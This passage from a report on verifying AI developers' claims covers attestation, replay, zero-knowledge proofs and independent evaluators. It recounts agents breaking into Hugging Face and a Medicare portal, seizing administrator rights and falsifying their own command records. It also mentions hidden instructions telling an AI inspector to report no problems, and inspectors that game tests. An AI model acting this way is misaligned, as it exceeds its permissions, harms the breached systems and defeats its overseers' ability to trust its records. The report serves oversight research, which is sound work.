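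If nobody made that comparison in time, the Verifier can fall back on customers' saved conversations, running the old prompts through the archived file and checking whether it would have produced the old answers. This should expose a file of zeros immediately and a different model once enough text has been checked. A slightly altered copy of M would be harder to detect, especially if nobody kept the original seeds and settings.

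### Old evidence shown again

An attestation can be genuine but out of date. Suppose a server runs the approved software in March and its chip signs a report of it. The laboratory then changes the software and shows the March report to a customer in September. The signature is still valid, and the report still matches the approved hashes.

The customer prevents this by sending a random number, called a nonce, before each report, because the March report can't contain a number chosen in September. With 128 random bits, the laboratory also has no realistic chance of collecting reports in advance for every possible nonce.

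A nonce requires a live exchange, so it doesn't help a Verifier who reads the evidence a year later or can't contact the server. Several substitutes work offline, each with a different weakness:

- **A counter that can only go up.** The chip adds one to the counter for each report and signs the new value. A Verifier who has already seen report 812 rejects any report numbered 812 or lower. If the next one it receives is number 820, it also knows that seven reports are missing. But a Verifier who has never seen a report from this chip can't tell whether 812 is the latest or the laboratory is holding back a hundred newer ones.
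- **A certificate that soon expires.** The server has to renew its certificate every week, for example, and an authority checks the server before each renewal. The Verifier needs only the certificate and an accurate clock. An honest server that loses its connection to the authority for more than a week will fail the check.
- **Countersigned time.** An outside authority timestamps the report, and the chip signs a public random value from that day in place of a nonce. Together they date the report, as they would a model's hash, if the authority is honest.

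Even with all three, the Verifier knows the server's state only at the moments the chip signed a report. The laboratory could run the approved software for a minute each morning, collect a report and switch to another program. More frequent reports at unpredictable times make this harder, as does software that erases the keys to customers' data when it shuts down.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem for an offline Verifier. When a manufacturer learns that somebody has extracted a chip's key, it revokes the key by adding it to a public list. A Verifier with last month's list will keep accepting the thief's signatures. Short-lived certificates limit the damage. If certificates last seven days, a thief who takes a key on Monday could renew its certificate just before the manufacturer revokes the key on Wednesday, and use the key until the following Wednesday, leaving the offline Verifier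 exposed for nine days. If nobody notices the theft, the authority keeps renewing the certificate and the Verifier remains exposed indefinitely.

A thief can also use the stolen key to sign a new report and date it 1 March. The Verifier should therefore reject old reports unless an outside authority countersigned them at the time. With that countersignature, M's March attestation remains credible after a theft in August. But the Verifier has to know when the theft took place, and a manufacturer often learns that a key has leaked without learning when.

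### Nobody challenged the result in time

Suppose the challenge period for a result backed by a deposit is seven days, and the only challenger checks for new results every ten days. On average, 30% of results become final before anyone checks them. A provider who knows the schedule will post a false result just after a check, so the challenger misses it every time. If recomputing a result takes two days, the challenger has to check at least every five days.

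More challengers reduce the risk. If each of three challengers independently has a 10% chance of being offline for the whole period, the chance that all three are offline is 0.1%. Their absences aren't independent if they all rent computers from the same cloud company, and an attacker with a lot to gain may try to knock them offline as the deadline approaches.

A longer period gives absent challengers time to return, but it also keeps the provider's deposit locked and delays the final result for customers. At 5% interest, locking up a $9 million deposit costs the provider about $8,600 for seven days and $111,000 for 90 days. A long period makes sense for a rare, important claim, such as M's safety score, and a short one for ordinary answers.

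Another option is to accept nothing until a Verifier has signed it. An absent Verifier then delays honest results, and anyone who can keep the Verifier offline can stop the whole service. For a safety test before a release, a delay is usually better than a false pass, but customers waiting for answers would probably rather get an unverified answer than wait.

The challenge period should also start only when challengers can get the data they need. Otherwise, the provider could publish a Merkle root and withhold the records until the seventh day, leaving challengers no time to find an error. Each round of the search for a disputed step has a deadline. A billion-step computation takes about 30 rounds, so if each round may take a day, the dispute can last a month. A party that loses its connection and misses a deadline may forfeit its deposit even if it was right.

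When the period ends, the provider gets its deposit back, but its signed result and Merkle root still exist. A contract can let customers sue over a false result for years afterwards if it also requires the provider to keep the records.

### The old computation won't run again

Replay can fail even if the data survives. Suppose the laboratory trained M on H100 chips in 2026 and a regulator replays a segment in 2031 on a newer type. The new chips add numbers in a different order, and the updated software chooses different routines, so the weights come out slightly different. The regulator can't tell whether the new equipment caused the difference or the laboratory lied about the original training.

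Exact replay can be hard even on the original machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a case where several GPUs share the work of a single layer and add up their partial results over a fast switch. For transfers above 128 MB, the standard fast method doesn't guarantee the order of the additions. Settings that do guarantee it lose 64–89% of the connection's bandwidth, so they propose writing a special routine for this step. If the laboratory trained M without such a routine, that run wouldn't be exactly repeatable even with a perfect archive.

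The laboratory can prepare for a late replay by saving the complete software environment, including drivers and compilers, and by keeping a few of the old machines. That works for some years, until spare parts run out. It can also save a reference segment that the Verifier watched and confirmed during training. In 2031, the regulator would replay this segment first to measure how much the new chips change the results, and set the tolerance for the disputed segments accordingly. A single reference may not represent the whole run, so the laboratory should save several from different stages.

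Zero-knowledge proofs work better than replay when the verifier is late, because the laboratory does the heavy computing while the original system still exists. A later verifier needs only the proof, the public values and a program to check them. The proof remains convincing until somebody breaks the cryptography behind it. However, it covers only the statements the laboratory chose to prove in 2026, so the regulator can't use it to answer a new question in 2031, as it could with replay.

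### Who chose the records after the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could reconstruct. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

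OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI ran the searches.

For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. The transcripts were useful for reconstructing the attack but poorly suited to estimating how many agents took part, because the search left out any transcript without those terms. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for a third visit in mid-August, found by searching for every run of the test between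 7 and 13 July that mentioned the agents' main message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

The investigators had a second record in a copy of that message board, which OpenAI had made on 20 July. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they recorded only a little over 90% of it.

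This resembles a financial auditor's test for completeness, except that both records came from OpenAI. A sample of 100 is also small. If a group of missing agents had written 1% of the messages, there would have been a 37% chance that the sample contained none of theirs.

The agents had damaged some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they had made the record of a command or its output differ from what happened. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique but couldn't exclude subtler uses. The agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out.

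METR saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, and OpenAI widened the investigators' access each time they returned. A less cooperative company could have stopped at 285 transcripts. If OpenAI had sent an outside party a Merkle root of all its test runs every hour, METR could have drawn its own sample from the tens of thousands of agents in the test and detected later edits. But commands that agents falsified before the log recorded them would still have looked genuine, and METR would have needed a separate record that the agents couldn't reach to find them.

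### The Medicare breach and its 83 days

Another of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website before the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

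OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

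Faster detection could have shortened the first delay. The second delay began after OpenAI knew, so better records or proofs would not have helped. A legal reporting deadline would address that delay, and an agreed contact required to confirm receipt would address the time the email spent unread. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company would support mandatory breach reporting.

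Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems missed it. OpenAI's records revealed the breach. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, those from the June run would have been gone by the time of the review, and Australia might never have found out. OpenAI is now reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, which requires almost a year of records.

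The first notice was also incomplete. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early notice often contains such mistakes, but it lets the victim change passwords and save its own logs before they expire. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

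OpenAI has since added live monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in testing contacts the internet without authorisation. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the new measures let it alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic testified at the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. Outsiders can't check that claim without access to the transcripts and some assurance that none are missing.

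An alarm can still come after the agent has copied the files. Preventing the harm requires a check before the action, such as a gateway that holds risky requests until somebody approves them. OpenAI trains these models to look up public statistics, so holding every request would defeat the purpose. The gateway would have to pick out the dangerous ones. In the Medicare case, the agent's commands might have looked like ordinary queries because it sent them through the portal's public reporting interface.

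## What if the verifier cannot be trusted?

Most of the checks so far protect the Verifier from a dishonest laboratory. The laboratory may also need protection from the Verifier, who could leak M's weights to a rival or falsely accuse the laboratory of cheating. The public worries instead that the Verifier will clear the laboratory because it depends on the laboratory for money or access. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, hiding more from the Verifier prevents leaks but makes a wrong verdict harder to spot.

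### A sealed place to check secrets

Shavit's protection against leaks is the isolated cluster mentioned earlier, which replays parts of a training run. His appendix sets out who supplies what:

1. The laboratory gives the Verifier only hashes of its settings, saved weights and training data.
2. The Verifier chooses which segments to check. To help it choose, the laboratory may also have to reveal how far the weights moved between snapshots.
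3. The Verifier enters the chosen hashes into the cluster and the laboratory enters the data itself. The cluster confirms that the two match.
4. The cluster replays the segment and outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.

To prevent leaks, the cluster must have no permanent storage and no connection to the outside world. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of chip and expects it will be hard to keep them compatible with the laboratories' equipment.

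Even a one-word result can leak secret information. If the Verifier may write its own test programs, it can write one that outputs "passed" whenever the first binary digit of a secret setting is 1. A thousand such programs would reveal up to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little to steal M's weights but enough to find out the learning rate, the number of layers and the rough mix of training data. The two sides should therefore agree on the programs in advance and limit how often the Verifier can run them.

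### Comparing warheads without learning their design

A country that dismantles nuclear warheads has a similar problem, because it wants to prove to inspectors that the warheads are real without showing how it built them. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each warhead with a reference warhead without ever recording a usable measurement of either.

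In their method, neutrons pass through the warhead into an array of detectors behind it. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the host country secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to the same figure everywhere. Suppose that figure is 10,000 and 3,000 neutrons get through a real warhead at one position. The host preloads that detector with 7,000 counts. Behind a real warhead, every detector ends up at about 10,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. A dummy that lets 3,500 neutrons through there would bring that detector's total to about 10,500.

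Neutron counts vary at random. A count of 10,000 is typically off by about 100, so an excess of 500 is easy to detect. The host has to vary the preloaded counts at random too, because otherwise the size of the variation would reveal how many counts came from the warhead.

The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other one. If the host made one set to suit the dummy, the inspector has an even chance of putting it behind the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about one in a thousand.

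All this assumes that the reference warhead is real. An inspector could choose one from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. For M, the inspector could similarly take the reference copy from a server that is serving customers instead of accepting a file from the laboratory's archive. The comparison is easier for AI models than for warheads, because copies of a file have the same hash, while no two warheads are exactly alike.

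### Questions chosen to expose a secret

A zero-knowledge proof makes the sealed building unnecessary, but some proofs hide the secret only from a Verifier who follows the rules. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind Verifier holds a red ball and a green one, and the Prover wants to prove that the colours differ. The Prover looks away while the Verifier either swaps the balls or leaves them, then says whether they were swapped. A Prover who can't see a difference has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The Verifier learns only that the colours differ, because it already knew whether it had swapped the balls each time.

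A dishonest Verifier could secretly replace one ball with a third whose colour it wants to know. The Prover's answer would then reveal that colour. A proof that stays zero-knowledge against a dishonest Verifier has to prevent this, for instance by making the Verifier first prove that it already knows the answer to its question. Many of the proof systems described earlier avoid the problem by deriving the questions from a hash of the Prover's messages, so the Verifier doesn't ask any.

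Even a proof that leaks nothing else reveals the statement it proves, including M's answer. If the Verifier can choose the prompts and demand a proven answer to each, it can collect millions of answers and use them to train a copy of M. A laboratory could limit this by capping the number of prompts.

### How much both sides can afford to show

Governments face a larger version of this problem, which Harack and colleagues treat as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection that reveals more makes cheating harder, but it also gives the inspecting country more information it could use against the other. A full list of data centres, for example, helps inspectors choose sites to visit and also helps an enemy choose targets for sabotage. Two countries that both want a limit on training might still refuse to sign an agreement if every inspection strict enough to detect cheating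 would reveal too much.

Sealed clusters and zero-knowledge proofs can make such agreements possible because they reveal less for the same chance of detection. Shavit adds that the strictest measures may make countries less likely to comply, as the history of arms control suggests. He also argues that an overhead of 1% of training compute would be much easier to accept than 20%. A weaker check that every country accepts may therefore detect more violations than a strict one that only honest countries allow.

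### Verdicts that others can repeat

The best protection against a false verdict is evidence that anyone can check. If a regulator wrongly announces that M's zero-knowledge proof is invalid, the laboratory can publish the proof, and anyone with the public commitment and the checking program can rerun the check.

Some of the faster methods require outsiders to trust the verifier when it reports a pass. In CommitLLM, for example, the verifier checks multiplications using numbers it must keep secret. An outsider can confirm an accusation by redoing the disputed multiplication with the public weights, but a pass convinces only someone who believes the verifier kept its numbers secret.

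A safety test usually comes with no proof, so the nearest substitute is for a second evaluator to repeat the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluation reports increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to bring out its abilities, and the checks on the results. A second evaluator would need most of this information, and access to the same version of M, to get a comparable result.

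Openness about the test lets a laboratory prepare for it. Shavit sees an advantage in letting Verifiers build up secret methods, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A Verifier could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing a commitment to its test before the laboratory submits M, then revealing the test after the verdict. The laboratory couldn't train M on the questions, and the Verifier couldn't invent a test afterwards to get the verdict it wanted, but each test would work only once because laboratories could prepare for it after it was revealed.

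### Three verifiers and a vote

Another safeguard is to ask several verifiers and count their votes. Suppose each of three verifiers is wrong 10% of the time, whether the laboratory is honest or not, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If the errors always coincide, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third verifiers add nothing. Real cases probably fall in between. If half of each verifier's errors come from a tool that all three use, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Three verifiers with different tools and training are therefore more useful than a larger group that runs the same software.

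The number of votes required for an accusation determines which kind of error is more common. With independent errors, the results are:

| Votes needed to accuse | Honest laboratory accused | Cheating laboratory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A single vote could be enough to start an investigation, while a large fine might require all three.

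Voting also limits the damage a corrupt verifier can do. If one of the three always clears the laboratory, a majority still catches a cheat 81% of the time, compared with 97.2% when all three are honest. If two are corrupt, the majority never catches a cheat. The laboratory should therefore not choose the panel. If two of ten available verifiers are corrupt and a public lottery picks three, there is a 6.7% chance that both corrupt verifiers are on the panel.

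However, each additional verifier could also leak what it sees. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of three leaks is about 3%. This is a reason to have all three work inside one sealed cluster instead of giving each a copy of M.

Two countries could also inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties. A country that leaks secrets or invents violations can then expect the same in return. The threat of retaliation deters abuse only if both countries have about as much to lose, which isn't the case if one has fifty large data centres and the other has two. The two countries might also agree to overlook each other's violations, so third countries would have reason to ask for their own observers.

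### Evaluators inside the companies

At the end of 2026, outside evaluation of leading models depends mostly on people and contracts and uses little of the cryptography described in this report. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

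Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is to do the work. On 15 October, it announced that it had given employee-level access to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

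The table compares the terms of four of these arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements.

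| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings without approval, after narrow redactions that it may publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
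| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, over four months | Two reports after redactions; what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, over six weeks from early December | A report after redactions, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

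METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

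OpenAI has offered METR access to records and saved versions of the model from its largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI concedes that the assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

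Transluce's terms include two useful safeguards. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and it will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then notice if OpenAI had redacted a finding merely because it was embarrassing. A regulator would be a better recipient, since the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

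### What redactions leave for the reader

METR had already spent 11 weeks examining how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, in a project that Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded programme. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence they had to leave out.

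Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality. Readers currently have to trust METR's judgment of how well the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

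METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. A METR review from May 2026 concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

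### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, for what a spokesperson described as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

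OpenAI disputed their account, saying that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work and that it was finalising contracts with assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a message that helps an evaluator may also break a company's confidentiality rules. The statements CNBC quotes don't settle whether that happened here. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous will tell them less. A written list of what employees may disclose to evaluators, with a promise not to punish them for it, would reduce uncertainty about what is allowed. By contrast, one term of Apollo's agreement requires the assessors to bring in OpenAI before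 any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on OpenAI's approved list.

### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that needs a laboratory's money has a reason to please it. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies also have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms, so Accenture doesn't meet the standard set out in an open letter from a group of evaluators. The letter argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

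METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that some staff involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). METR can afford to refuse fees because it announced about $71 million in promised donations over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. But it still depends on the companies for access to their models, which donations can't replace.

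A laboratory that controls access can also limit an evaluation without influencing the verdict. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary.

Licensing verifiers would take some of this power from the laboratories. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Two members of Congress included the idea in the FRONTIER Act in July. California's governor has signed one law that sets up a framework for these organisations and another that creates a registry of AI auditors.

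Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, evaluators could start approving everything to keep their clients. Licensing evaluators won't prevent this if developers can still choose the most lenient one and pay it directly. Assigning evaluators by lottery and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to would remove most of the incentive.

### AI systems as inspectors

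There are already too many records for people to read. Anthropic testified that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and if all of them read one transcript a minute, they would need almost 20 years of working time to read 100 million. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

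AI inspectors could get better, and unlike human inspectors, they wouldn't have to leave with knowledge of a rival's methods. An AI inspector could read M's training data and code inside a sealed cluster and output a short verdict, and the operators could then erase the machine, along with any memory of the secrets.

But somebody would have to verify the inspector. The laboratory controls much of what the inspector reads and could hide instructions in the records, such as a comment in a program telling any AI reader to report no problems. An inspector built by the same laboratory as M might also share M's blind spots or treat M leniently. Using many copies of one model doesn't solve this, because they would mostly make the same errors.

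The methods for checking M can establish which inspector produced a verdict. Both sides could commit to the inspector's weights and instructions beforehand, and a third party could replay its work. This would show that nobody had swapped the inspector or edited its output, but not that its judgement was sound.

When an inspector reports a violation, a person can check the claim fairly easily by reading the transcript or line of code it cites. A report that a million transcripts contain no violation is harder to check because there is nothing to cite. People can test the inspector by planting known violations among the records. If it finds all of 60 planted cases, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those.

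That figure applies only if the inspector treats planted violations like real ones. Evaluators already worry that models recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them, and an AI inspector could do the same. The planted cases therefore have to look like ordinary records, and people still need to reread a random sample of the records it cleared.
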